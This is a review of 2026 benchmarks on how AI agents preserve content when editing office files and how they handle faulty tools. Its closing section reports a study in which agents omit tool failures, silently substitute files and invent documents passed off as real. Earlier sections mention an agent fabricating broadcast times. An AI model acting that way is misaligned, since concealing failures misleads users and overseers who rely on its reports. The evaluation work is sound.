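*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) presents OfficeEditBench, a September 2026 test that focuses on whether agents preserve existing content when they edit files. Each of its 170 tasks has a contract that lists the changes the agent must make and the content it must protect. For a strict pass, the agent must make every listed change and preserve all the protected content. Some tasks also require the agent to ask the user a question before starting.

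In one task, someone has swapped two digits in a workbook's figure for California's January electricity total. The workbook has 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the approved records imply 20,075,477. The agent has to correct the workbook, the chart in the presentation and the conclusions that rely on the figure, without changing the raw records or the figures for other states and months. All three products in the test passed this task.

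The products were the AI assistants WorkBuddy and Doubao, and Codex running a GPT-6 model. Their strict passes fell sharply as the tasks grew:

| Tasks | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one file, a local edit | 43 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 42 of 50 |
| Medium: business edits, some across linked files | 37 of 70 | 35 of 70 | 44 of 70 |
| Hard: a workbook, a presentation and a document | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

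On the hard tasks, the products nearly always returned a complete set of readable files. WorkBuddy did so 46 times (92%), Codex 49 (98%) and Doubao 50 (100%). A user who checked only whether the files arrived and opened would have seen few failures.

In the hard tasks, each workbook has at least 160,000 rows, each presentation more than 100 slides and each document at least 86 pages. The checker applies between 34 and 63 checks to each delivered set of files, and a single failed check fails the task. This strictness alone could produce low scores. An agent with a 97% chance of passing each of 50 independent checks would pass all of them only about one time in five.

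The products did much worse than that. On the checks for requested changes alone, Codex averaged 44 points out of 100 and Doubao 35, and no product made every requested change in any hard task. Strict preservation rules therefore do not fully explain the zeros. The zeros also do not mean that every file was useless, since an output with one small fault counts as a failure, as does one with thirty serious faults.

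### A visible sheet and a frozen average

The easy tasks give the clearest example of unrequested damage. Codex made the requested change in all 50 of them but failed eight, all in Excel. Wu and Wu compared the files before and after and found that a hidden worksheet named "Lists" had become visible in all eight. They did not establish which step in the edit caused this. If the sheet had held salaries, as in the earlier example, anyone who received the file could have read them.

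In one medium task, WorkBuddy produced a workbook with the right current values and a correct chart, but one cell, like the manager's frozen total, no longer updated when the source data changed. The person who ran the test reported that WorkBuddy had replaced an AVERAGE formula with a constant. The stored checks confirm that the cell no longer behaved like a formula, but they do not show the replacement itself.

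Two of WorkBuddy's other failures involved ordinary prose. One request changed the definition of a late flight to a delay of 15 minutes or more. WorkBuddy updated the rule but left a flight with a 15-minute delay labelled "on time" in two other places. Another request moved a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance. WorkBuddy wrote the new deadline but dropped the condition that the supplier must first send a compliant invoice. In a real contract, that omission could cost more than a broken formula, and handling file formats more carefully would not prevent it.

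Wu and Wu acknowledge weaknesses in their checker. It rejected one of Codex's charts for showing 20.075477 million megawatt-hours, the exact approved figure, because the reference answer had rounded it to 20.0755. It rejected some speaker notes partly for lacking a particular Chinese phrase, although the notes gave the same information in other words. Doubao passed only one of the 20 easy PowerPoint tasks, but in the other 19 a structural check failed early, and the checker marked all later items wrong without being able to assess them. No human judged whether the rejected files would have been acceptable at work.

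The comparison between products is also imprecise. Some results came from second or third attempts, Doubao's hard results followed reruns and corrections, and the 50 hard tasks reuse four sets of source material. The reference answers are public, and Wu and Wu cannot show that the agents had no access to them. However, retries and leaked answers would tend to raise scores, so they are unlikely to explain the zeros. The checker accepted a correct reference solution for every hard task, so it was possible to pass each one.

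### WordEval: agents against people in Word

Claude Code with Opus 5 achieved the best result in any of these tests, passing 87.1% of the 642 cases in WordEval, which Park and colleagues published in November 2026. The other seven systems passed between 44.5% and 66.7%. Of the cases, 546 require one edit, such as making a word bold, and 96 require several, such as inserting a chart under a heading and then adding labels to it.

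Three people did the same tasks in Word and averaged 82.8%. They first worked from memory and Word's menus, and could then try again with web searches or an AI tutor, but had to do the editing themselves. One of them scored 88.3%, slightly above Opus 5. The people averaged 85.2% on single edits, close to Opus 5's 87.5%, but only 69.4% on combined edits, where Opus 5 scored 84.4%. Three people are too few to represent office workers, but their results do show that a colleague can't be assumed to get a perfect score.

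Of Opus 5's 83 failures, 24 were missing documents and 59 were the valid but faulty files mentioned earlier. In 23 of the 59, the right object was present with the wrong setting, such as a different shadow or footnotes numbered in the wrong style. Another 20 had a structural fault. For some pictures, for instance, Word reported an effect as present, but the saved file lacked the image layer that Word normally stores with it. Seven documents lacked an element, usually part of an equation. Four had the wrong content, four had a change in the wrong place, and one had a change nobody requested.

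The test documents explain much of the apparent contradiction with OfficeEditBench, where unrequested changes were common. Park and colleagues built each input file to contain little beyond what the edit needed, so an agent had few hidden sheets, old comments or unrelated tables to damage. Their preservation checks also cover only selected properties of each file.

Some of the 59 files might have satisfied a user. In a few equations, Opus 5's only mistake was an invisible character that didn't change how the page looked. Three people also judged 258 valid documents produced by agents. The checker rejected 28 of the 167 documents that most of the judges accepted, but passed only 5 of the 91 that most of them rejected. Comparing images of the pages was far less reliable. At one common-sense threshold, 99% similarity to the reference, it passed 41 of those 91.

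Agents also still fail in obvious ways. GPT-5.6 in Codex produced no document or an invalid one in 18.4% of all WordEval cases, and agents sometimes produce corrupted files when they attempt whole freelance projects.

### Formatting by example, and other tests

Office workers rarely list every property they want and instead say something like "make this table match the others". Ding and colleagues tested how agents handle such requests, using 280 edits to real Word documents from the web. They reset the formatting of one object, such as a heading or a chart, and asked agents to restore it. One version of the request listed every setting, another named an object to match, and the vaguest told the agent to work out the right formatting from the rest of the document.

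Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best, passing 62.9% of the tasks when given a full list of settings, 77.1% when given an object to match and 40.7% when given neither. Copying an example was apparently easier for it than translating a long description into Word's codes. Nine people averaged 42.5% across the three versions, compared with 60.2% for Opus 4.6. They got about the same share of individual settings right, but they tended to overlook one or two, and a single omission failed the task.

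These pass rates cover only the object the agent was supposed to change. Ding and colleagues scored preservation separately, and the ranking changed:

| System | Correct target | Nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 60.2% | 90.6% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 43.8% | 89.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 41.5% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.2 | 36.0% | 90.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 55.7% |
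| Kimi CLI, Kimi K2.6 | 31.5% | 85.1% |

GPT-5.5 was better than GLM 5.2 at making the requested edit but much worse at leaving the rest of the document unchanged. Weaker systems may look better at preservation than they are, because an agent that does nothing also preserves everything, but this cannot explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and the two Claude models. The harness might explain it, but no model ran in both Codex and Claude Code, so the test cannot separate the effect of the harness from that of the model.

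A side experiment shows that looking at the page is an unreliable way to catch formatting changes. The researchers gave GPT-5.5 pictures of a document before and after its formatting had changed, along with a checklist of 81 properties. It found only 35% of the changes. It usually noticed colour and bold type but often missed spacing and fonts.

Many spreadsheet tests give less attention to preservation. Jiang and colleagues compared earlier tests and found that neither SpreadsheetBench, which draws on questions from online forums, nor FINCH, which covers finance and accounting work, explicitly tested for it. Of the tests they compared, only DELEGATE-52 did, and it simulates repeated edits to text-based files. A high score on a spreadsheet test may therefore show that the requested cells are right without showing whether the other sheets changed.

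### Why the scores differ so much

The headline figures alone could lead a reader to conclude either that agents edit office files better than people do or that agents cannot edit them at all.

| Test | Best agent score | People's average | What a pass covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordEval | 87.1% | 82.8% | Requested properties and selected protected content |
| DocOps | 67.1% | Not tested | Requested edits and selected protected content |
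| WordInferBench | 60.2% | 42.5% | Every changed setting of one object |
| OfficeEditBench, hard tasks | 0% | Not tested | Every check on three linked files |

The human scores help separate the difficulty of a test from the ability of the agents. People scored about half as much on WordInferBench as on WordEval, a gap unlikely to reflect a difference in their skill with Word. WordInferBench often requires a dozen or so exact settings at once, many of them hard to see. The agents' low scores on it reflect that standard as well as their mistakes.

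Dependence between edits has a separate effect, and WordEval measures it better than DocOps because it tests the same operations alone and in combination. When edits affected each other through the page layout, 28% of the operations that a system could do alone failed in combination. For other kinds of combination, 5% to 9% failed. The failure rate was, surprisingly, lowest when an early edit changed which objects the later ones applied to. Some dependencies are evidently much harder for agents than others, so the number of steps in a job is a poor guide to its risk.

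The harness can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the DocOps tasks in DocTools and 64.8% in Codex without skills. But no single harness is best for every model. Qwen3.6-27B passed 47.6% in Terminus-2, a simple harness that lets the model run commands, and 24.8% in Codex without skills. A company that uses a model in a different product from the one tested may get results quite different from the published score.

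Newer models account for some of the spread in results. WordEval tested Opus 5, while DocOps and WordInferBench tested older models, and current ones would probably do better on both. But Codex was running a GPT-6 model when it failed all 50 hard tasks in OfficeEditBench, so a recent model can still fail on large, linked files. All four tests also start each task with a fresh file, whereas an office workbook may already be damaged by several earlier edits.

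## Simulations of repeated editing

Measuring damage that builds up over many edits would normally require a correct version of the file after every step. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this by following each edit with its inverse, so the final document should match the original. Its test, DELEGATE-52, came out in April 2026 and covers 19 models and 52 kinds of document, including ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystal structures and weaving patterns.

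### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

One of the documents is a real ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model is instructed to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, then to merge those files into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger. An edit followed by its inverse is called a round trip and counts as two interactions. The idea comes from machine translation, where researchers translate a text into another language and back to see what is preserved.

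The model does the second step in a new session and sees only the files from the first step. If the split lost a payment, the merge cannot restore it. The next round trip starts from the damaged ledger with a different task, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, or rewriting the ledger in the format of another accounting program. Ten round trips make a run of 20 interactions.

The test has 310 sets of documents, called work environments, and 2,125 pairs of instructions. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token averages about three quarters of an English word). It also contains related files that the tasks do not require. For the ledger, these include a chart of accounts and the organisation's expense policy.

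In the main experiment, the models had no tools, so they were not agents. They received all the files as text and wrote out the new versions in full, which is the riskiest way to edit an existing file.

### What the score measures

Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each kind of document that splits it into parts and compares those, because a letter-by-letter comparison would penalise harmless changes, such as writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g. For a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but reordering the ingredients does not.

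The result is a similarity between 0 and 1. The main measure is the reconstruction score after k interactions:

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ<sub>k/2</sub>)

Here s is the original document and ŝ<sub>k/2</sub> is the version after k/2 round trips. An RS@20 of 0.75, or 75%, means that the document's score has fallen 25 points after ten round trips.

The researchers required each scoring program to deduct at least a proportional amount for missing material, so a ledger that lost 10 of its 100 entries could score at most 90% and might score less. A 25% drop in score therefore does not mean that 25% of the lines are wrong. It also does not mean that one edit in four goes wrong, though IT Brew, a trade publication, incorrectly reported that the best models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time".

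Models judged the damage poorly, though using them would have been simpler. GPT-5.4 rated how well documents matched their originals. On the harder cases, where the two documents were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores. Model judges tended to overrate documents that looked right but contained serious errors.

Under this method, a model that ignored both instructions and returned the original file would get a perfect score. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 steps. The tested model had attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of them, and only part in 16.7%. These partial attempts probably raise the scores somewhat, since a half-finished edit is easier to reverse.

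### Results after 20 interactions

Every model lost content. The three best lost an average of 25 points, and all 19 together lost an average of 50.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
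| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Python programs were the exception. Seventeen of the 19 models kept them almost intact, scoring 98% or above, the level Laban and colleagues count as ready for delegation. No model reached that level in more domains than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did so in 11 of the 52. The researchers link the models' strength in code to training, where developers can check programs automatically and reward a model for getting them right.

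After a single round trip, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% on science and engineering files but 89.9% on everyday documents, which are closer to ordinary office work. It preserved repetitive, heavily structured text best and natural prose worst. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local changes to wording, although the correlations were small. Scores also fell when tasks combined several operations, with GPT-5.2 averaging 94.0% on tasks with one operation and 82.6% on tasks with five.

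These scores are already old. The OpenAI models range from a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4, and none of the 19 models is as recent as the Opus 5 model that Park and colleagues tested in Word. OpenAI's final scores rose quickly, from 48.3% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 60.5% for GPT-5.1 in November, 66.1% for GPT-5.2 in December and 71.5% for GPT-5.4. Models from late 2026 would probably score higher, though how much higher is unknown. A model with equal losses on each of ten round trips would have to preserve 99.8% every time to finish at 98%.

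### Why the losses slow down

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip. Its measured score after ten was much higher than 55.6% (0.943<sup>10</sup>), the score it would have had if each later trip had preserved the same share of what remained.

| Round trips | Constant compounding | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 88.9% | 89.3% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 71.5% |

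The calculation applies the average loss to every document, but actual losses are uneven. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip that lowers a document's score by at least 10 points. These failures account for 81% of the losses in GPT-5.4's runs and 81% to 97% across the 19 models. Many of the other round trips do little or no harm. An average of 94.3% could mean that nine out of ten documents come back perfect and one loses 57 points.

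Large drops alone would not slow the decline. If every document faced the same risk on every round trip, the average would still fall to about 55.6%. The risk must therefore be uneven, and the figures on critical failures also suggest this. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure on the first round trip in 13.9% of its runs. If that risk had stayed constant, 78% of runs would have had at least one critical failure by the tenth trip, but only 55% did. Fragile documents evidently tend to fail early, and sturdier ones, such as Python programs, then keep the average from falling as fast.

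Repeating a task also improves scores. The environments have about seven tasks each on average, so most runs of ten round trips include repeats. In a side experiment on 50 of the domains, GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1% when it did a single task ten times and at 66.9% when it did a mixture of tasks on the same documents. (The paper's text gives 88.5% for the repeated task, but its table lists that figure after 16 interactions, and the full run has 20.) A model that can do a task once without damage can often do it again, but each new kind of task brings new ways to fail. The work done on an office document that passes between departments is probably closer to the mixture.

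Few documents scored near the average of 71.5%. About 45% of GPT-5.4's runs had no critical failure. The other 55% lost roughly 48 points each to such failures, although later steps sometimes recovered part of the loss. Someone who delegated one ledger would probably get it back either in fairly good condition or badly damaged.

Uneven risk also explains how two models can start with similar scores and end far apart. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after one round trip but 48.3% and 64.1% after ten. Critical failures had affected 14.9% of GPT-5's runs after the first round trip, against 18.5% of Kimi's. GPT-5 had more after three round trips (42.1% against 33.7%) and after ten (71.5% against 61.3%). Its critical failures also lowered the score more per affected run. The first round trip tests only one of the tasks in each environment, so it doesn't show how a model will do on the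 others, and short tests may therefore not predict performance on long jobs.

### Missing entries and altered entries

The stronger models damage documents in a way that is harder to see. Laban and colleagues separated missing content from altered content by counting items, such as ledger entries, in the 38 domains where a count made sense. If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and a score of 70%, the ten missing entries account for 10 of the 30 lost points. The other 20 points count as corruption, meaning entries that are present but wrong.

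Missing items accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and the small GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Counting entries slightly overstates corruption, because the number stays the same when a model drops one payment and invents another. A separate analysis, based on labels for individual failures, found a smaller difference, with deletion making up 28% of the failures for Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o.

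Which checks are useful depends on whether an error deletes content or alters it. Shanti Greene, who heads data science at the software company AnswerRocket, told IT Brew that teams should compare word counts when a document is not supposed to change. That would catch a ledger that had lost a tenth of its entries, but not one in which a payment of 340 had become 430.

### Longer documents, extra files and tools

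The damage grows with the size of the document. Laban and colleagues took one document from each of five domains, including accounting, calendars and spreadsheets, and cut it to different lengths. After two interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 90.1% on documents of about 10,000 tokens, or around 7,500 words of prose. After 20 interactions, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%. The experiment was small, with five documents and one model, but the direction is clear, and many office files are longer than any of those tested.

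Irrelevant files also lowered scores, mostly after many interactions. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 points after 20, to 77.8%. Three older OpenAI models finished between 3 and 8 points higher without the extra files. A user can get some of this benefit by giving the model only the files it needs.

Some runs continued to 100 interactions by repeating the same tasks. In those runs, GPT-5.4's score fell 27 points in the first 20 interactions, then declined more slowly, losing another 14 points over the next 80 to reach 58.7%.

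The result that matters most for agents is that tools did not help. Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a simple harness in which they could read, write and delete files and run Python programs. In principle, a model could then change a few lines and leave the rest alone. All four did worse:

| Model | Without tools, after 20 interactions | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
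| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

The models often did not take advantage of their tools. GPT-4.1 wrote out files directly in 75% of its edits and used code in 10%, while GPT-5.4 used the two methods almost equally. The researchers had also left out tasks that a short program could finish alone, such as sorting a table, because they wanted edits that required some understanding of the text. For GPT-5.4, the gap was 5.1 points after one round trip and 3.2 after ten.

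### Microsoft's objections to a broad reading

Laban, Schnabel and Neville all work at Microsoft, which sells AI tools for office work. Their paper drew enough attention that the company published a clarification. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and a diagnostic tool. It restates the main result as a loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the range for the five best models in the test, and puts the average loss for Python below 1%. Microsoft does not retract the results, but it objects to reading them as a judgment of AI at work.

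In the simulation, nobody checks the ledger between instructions. In an office, someone might notice after the first split that half the travel expenses were missing and restore the earlier version. One such correction could prevent most of the damage in a run, since so much of it comes from a few large failures. But large failures may not be obvious, because the score also falls when many entries are present but wrong.

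Microsoft also points out, fairly, that the harness was much simpler than a commercial product, which may add verification steps and tools built for a particular kind of file. The harness required a model to write something before finishing but never compared the new file with the old one. For the ledger, even a short program could check that the split files together had the same number of entries and the same total as the original. In the DocOps tests, too, the same model did far better in some harnesses than in others. But Microsoft gives no DELEGATE-52 scores for commercial products, so its claim that they can reduce the damage is plausible but unmeasured.

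*RevGuard* (2026), a November experiment with a stricter harness, provides better evidence for the objection. Before an edit begins, a contract fixes which parts of the document the agent may change and what must stay the same. The agent can preview and undo its changes, but it cannot widen its own permissions during the edit. In a stress test with deliberate faults, the contracts kept every fault out of the saved documents, while a cruder method of patching files let through more than a hundred in each package of tests. Attempts to safely replace whole files rarely succeeded.

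Contracts of this kind work best for local edits. If a manager wants one travel figure corrected, the contract can protect everything else in the file. To split a ledger, the agent must be allowed to move every entry, so the contract would have to rely on rules, such as one that the total must stay the same. An error that breaks no rule, such as a payment filed under the wrong category, would still get through.

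The documents in DELEGATE-52 are also plain text. The test has a spreadsheet domain but no .xlsx files, so it cannot detect a hidden sheet becoming visible or a chart losing its link. Its results could understate or overstate the damage agents do to native files. A native file has more that can break, as the tests on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files show, but an agent that edits one cell through a library does not have to retype the thousands of others.

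Microsoft notes that the score does not measure whether the model completed the task. Laban told IT Brew that the results "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction." In the ledger example, a model could file half the travel expenses under office supplies and then merge everything back in date order. The final ledger could match the original exactly and score 100%, even though the split files the user wanted were wrong.

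### How closely a round trip resembles office work

The individual edits are realistic. Laban and colleagues devised them by imagining what an auditor, a treasurer or a grant writer might want from each document, and accountants do split ledgers and combine files. But the sequence is artificial, because every second edit undoes the one before, and few people split a ledger by category in order to merge it again.

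This affects the results in several ways, not all of which favour the models. Most office edits are smaller than those in the test. Correcting a date or adding a paragraph leaves nearly all of a document unchanged, whereas Laban and colleagues chose tasks that transform much of it. Twenty small corrections would probably do less damage than twenty reorganisations. The score also combines two edits. If GPT-5.4's first-trip loss divides equally between them, each edit preserved about 97%.

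Some of the loss may come only from reversing the edits. To make certain edits reversible, the instructions require the model to keep an extra file recording, for example, the original order of the sections. A model could rearrange the sections perfectly but write a faulty record, and the document would then be restored in the wrong order. That error would not affect an office worker who only wanted the new order. The score cannot show whether the edit or its reversal went wrong.

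Requiring every edit to have an inverse also excludes common jobs. Nobody can recover a ten-page report from its one-page summary, and a request to improve the style of a letter has no exact reverse because it has no single correct answer. A small side experiment with photographs had the same problem. One task was to render a picture in the style of Van Gogh and then restore the original, but the painted version loses some of the photograph's detail. The best image models finished at around 30%, and even a perfect one might have scored well below 100%.

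In other respects the test is easier than office work. Its documents are short and its instructions are complete, whereas real users often leave things out and then change their minds. Laban and colleagues argue that more realistic conditions would make the damage worse. That is likely for longer documents, which they tested, and less certain for conversations, because a user can add confusion but can also point out a mistake.

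A simulation closer to office work would make permanent changes to the document. *LEDGER* (2026), which presents a system for editing long documents, includes 160 cases with three to five edits that depend on one another. Wu and Wu have proposed, but not yet run, a test in which the agent must withdraw one approved change, keep a later one and update everything that depends on either. For example, a manager might cancel January's travel correction but keep a new supplies figure, and the agent would have to update the total, the chart and the text on the slide. Such requests are common, but testing them requires preparing a correct answer for each combination of changes, work that round-trip tests avoid.

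## Experiments with faulty tools, and what agents report afterwards

Bug reports seldom record what an agent did after a tool failed, but researchers can find out through fault injection. A layer of code between the agent and its tools replaces the real result with an error or a wrong value at a chosen step. The researchers know what the tool should have returned, so they can judge both what the agent does next and what it tells the user at the end.

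### Four faults in 24 tasks

For *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University adapted 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Its travel-booking, stock-trading, messaging and file services run as small programs on the tester's own machine, so Kraishan could make any call fail. Each run contained one fault or none:

| Fault | What the agent received | Agent treated it as a problem |
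|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error | 91.6% |
| Missing tool | An error | 91.2% |
| Renamed parameter | An error | 91.2% |
| Wrong value | A normal-looking result | 58.8% |
| None | The correct result | 26.8% |

The layer produced wrong values by changing a number by 20% to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. The record behind the tool stayed correct, and an agent that repeated the call would have received the right answer.

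Six models did 1,920 runs between them. Kraishan left out 226 in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. In the rest, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the call had worked, so in some of the 58.8% they would probably have reported one even if the value had been correct.

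The three kinds of error message had almost the same effect, although one calls for a retry, another for a corrected request and the third for a different plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to error messages and pay much less attention to what a result contains. The figures fit this conclusion, but it is a little harsh on the agents. An agent can notice that a list has lost an item since the last call, but a bank balance that is 20% too low may contradict nothing else in the task, and a careful person could miss it too.

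A second model decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem, based on the tool call, the result and the agent's next words. It was not told which runs had a fault, and its decisions matched Kraishan's labels in 85.9% of 92 sampled runs. If an agent recognised a wrong value but wrote nothing about it, the run counted as a miss.

The models tested were small or old by the time the paper came out in October 2026. They were Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Alibaba's Qwen3, with one version in each family that reasons at length before acting and one that does not. The reasoning versions noticed 9.3 points fewer faults and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered no more often. Qwen3 showed the largest differences, and three pairs of models are too few to establish a rule about reasoning.

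### Two clean runs often disagree

To measure the damage, Kraishan compared the final state of the services in each faulty run with their final state when the same model did the same task without a fault. Even with working tools, the same model often does something different on the same task, and two runs without a fault matched only 63.3% of the time. After a wrong value, the faulty and fault-free runs matched in 60.4% of cases.

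The match rates for timeouts (59.6%) and renamed parameters (59.2%) were also within this ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly made the outcome worse, with a match rate of 39.9%. An experimenter who treated one clean run as the correct answer would have blamed the other three faults for losses that chance could explain.

Kraishan points out that the result for wrong values is less reassuring than it looks, because the comparison covers only what the agent did to the services and not what it told the user. If a user asks how much a customer owes and the agent reads the wrong balance, the user gets the wrong figure, but the final state is still correct because the agent changed no records.

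### Wrong values in e-commerce data

*RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on e-commerce work such as recommending products and summarising live sales broadcasts. The tasks came from nine workflows already in commercial use.

In Kraishan's runs, each agent reached the fault by its own route, so two models could meet it after doing quite different things. Zhang and colleagues removed that difference. They gave every model the same record of earlier tool calls and let it continue from there. Each of the 167 cases came in three versions, in which the last part of the record contained the correct value, a plausible wrong value or an obvious failure. The researchers then measured how often the agent completed the task:

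| Model | Correct value | Obvious failure | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Range of all ten | 71.6–82.7% | 50.7–56.4% | 27.7–40.3% |

These success rates are probably too low. In a sample of 100 runs, most of the human judges accepted the answer in 89, while the automatic judge accepted it in 69. But the same automatic judge scored all three versions, so the differences between the columns are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

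The models noticed 21% to 34% of the wrong values and 47% to 59% of the obvious failures. Both ranges are well below Kraishan's figures, although most of the models were newer. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting an error as noticed only if the agent identified it and then acted on it. The experiments therefore don't give a general rate at which agents notice bad data, but both found that agents notice a wrong value much less often than an error message.

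Agents noticed 34% of shifted numbers but only about 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow. The researchers suggest this is because an agent can check a number against its source, while a wrong category looks odd only in context. In an office, an expense in the wrong category would therefore be harder to catch than one with the wrong amount.

One run shows how such an error can spread. The researchers changed the category of an article in a user's reading history from stocks to cats. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, then checked the user's videos, found comedy and daily life, and took the absence of finance videos as evidence of an interest in pets. It recommended canned cat food and litter boxes, although the request mentioned an interest in news about the battery manufacturer CATL.

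Agents could have recovered by repeating the original call, because the tool no longer returned the wrong value. They did this in only 147 of 1,575 runs, about 9%. When agents had noticed the error, they completed the task in 65.5% of the runs where they repeated the call and 38.7% of those where they did not. Getting the right data back was not always enough to complete the task. One agent recovered the correct start and end times of a broadcast and used them in its next call, but later replaced them with a ten-minute window it had made up.

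Many real faults would be harder to recover from, because repeating the request would give the same result. The company-search service that ignored a badly written size filter would ignore it again, and an invoice server that returns at most 100 records would return the same 100.

### Telling the agent to check

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Kraishan told Haiku 4.5 to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was what it expected. In runs with a wrong value, the model treated the result as a problem 59.6% of the time with the instruction and 60.6% without it. *Tools Fail* (Sun et al., 2024) had found that a short warning did help, but the models in that study only had to accept or reject a single result, while Haiku had to notice the fault in the middle of a longer job.

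Zhang and colleagues made the check a separate step, requiring the agent to consider whether each result was trustworthy and needed verification before using it. All three models in this test noticed more errors and repeated more calls, and GLM-5.2 repeated the original call more than three times as often. But success rates rose only modestly overall, and Opus 4.8's did not rise.

An instruction can evidently make an agent check more carefully, at least when it adds a separate step, but neither experiment shows that this makes the finished work much more reliable. Checking against independent information would probably help more. For the invoices, the harness could compare the number the agent received with the number the accounting service has on record.

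### Tool errors in successful and failed jobs

Faulty tools may not cause most agent failures at work, although these experiments might suggest that they do. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) at ServiceNow gave agents 330 tasks in the company's software, which businesses use to manage IT support. The tasks included reporting an incident and ordering a laptop. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, working by typed commands, met tool errors at similar rates in the tasks it completed and the tasks it failed. It usually recovered from individual errors, and the researchers attribute its failures to an inability to make progress rather than to unreliable tools.

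*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern from 970 runs of scientific work, such as measuring cell migration in microscope images. At least one tool error occurred in 94.2% of the successful runs and 80.7% of the failed ones.

Both analyses count mainly errors that a program can recognise, such as a rejected request or a timeout, so a well-formed wrong answer counts as a successful call. Bechard and colleagues describe a similar case in ServiceNow, which lets an administrator act as another user. The agent sent a request to what looked like the right address for this feature and received a success code, but nothing had changed, because the feature depends on browser cookies. The agent failed all ten tasks of this kind, more than a tenth of its roughly 87 failures.

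The finding also provides little evidence about tools that do not exist. Other agents in the study had a fixed menu of 83 tools from an MCP server, and the menu lacked tools needed for 210 of the 330 tasks. Sonnet 4.6 completed 11.5% of the tasks with this menu and 72.6% with a single general tool that could send any request to ServiceNow. One agent with the fixed menu had to order an iPad. It found the item in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it created a support ticket instead.

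The results are therefore compatible with Kraishan's, where a missing tool was the only fault that clearly changed the final state. Agents encounter many visible errors and recover from most of them, so the number of error messages is a poor guide to whether the job was done correctly.

Retrying after an error could itself cause damage, for example by creating the same record twice, but Bechard and colleagues found little of this. The agent that used typed commands created a duplicate in two of the 200 runs that each called for one new record, and the automatic check passed one of those two. The agent also sent an unrequested change in nine of the 465 runs that asked only for information.

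### Whether the agent tells the user

Suppose again that an accounting service returns 100 of 240 unpaid invoices, and the agent reports that customers owe 41,500. The agent may not have noticed that the list was incomplete. It may have noticed, and perhaps written "there may be more" while working, but left the problem out of its report. Or it may have stated something false, such as that it had gone through every unpaid invoice. The user sees the same wrong total in each case, but the remedies differ. For example, an instruction to disclose problems does little to help an agent that has not noticed any.

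In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) focused on obstacles that an agent could hardly overlook. They gave 11 models 200 tasks in which a tool was broken or missing, a file lacked the answer, or a document did not exist. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent had admitted the problem.

| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool broken | Did not mention the failure | 62.5% |
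| File lacks the answer | Did not mention the gap | 76.4% |
| File unreadable, similar file beside it | Used the other file without saying so | 53.6% |
| No tool for downloading a document | Did not mention the failure | 72.0% |
| No tool for downloading a document | Invented the file and passed it off as real | 22.3% |
| Document does not exist | Did not mention the failure | 60.7% |
| Document does not exist | Invented the file and passed it off as real | 45.0% |

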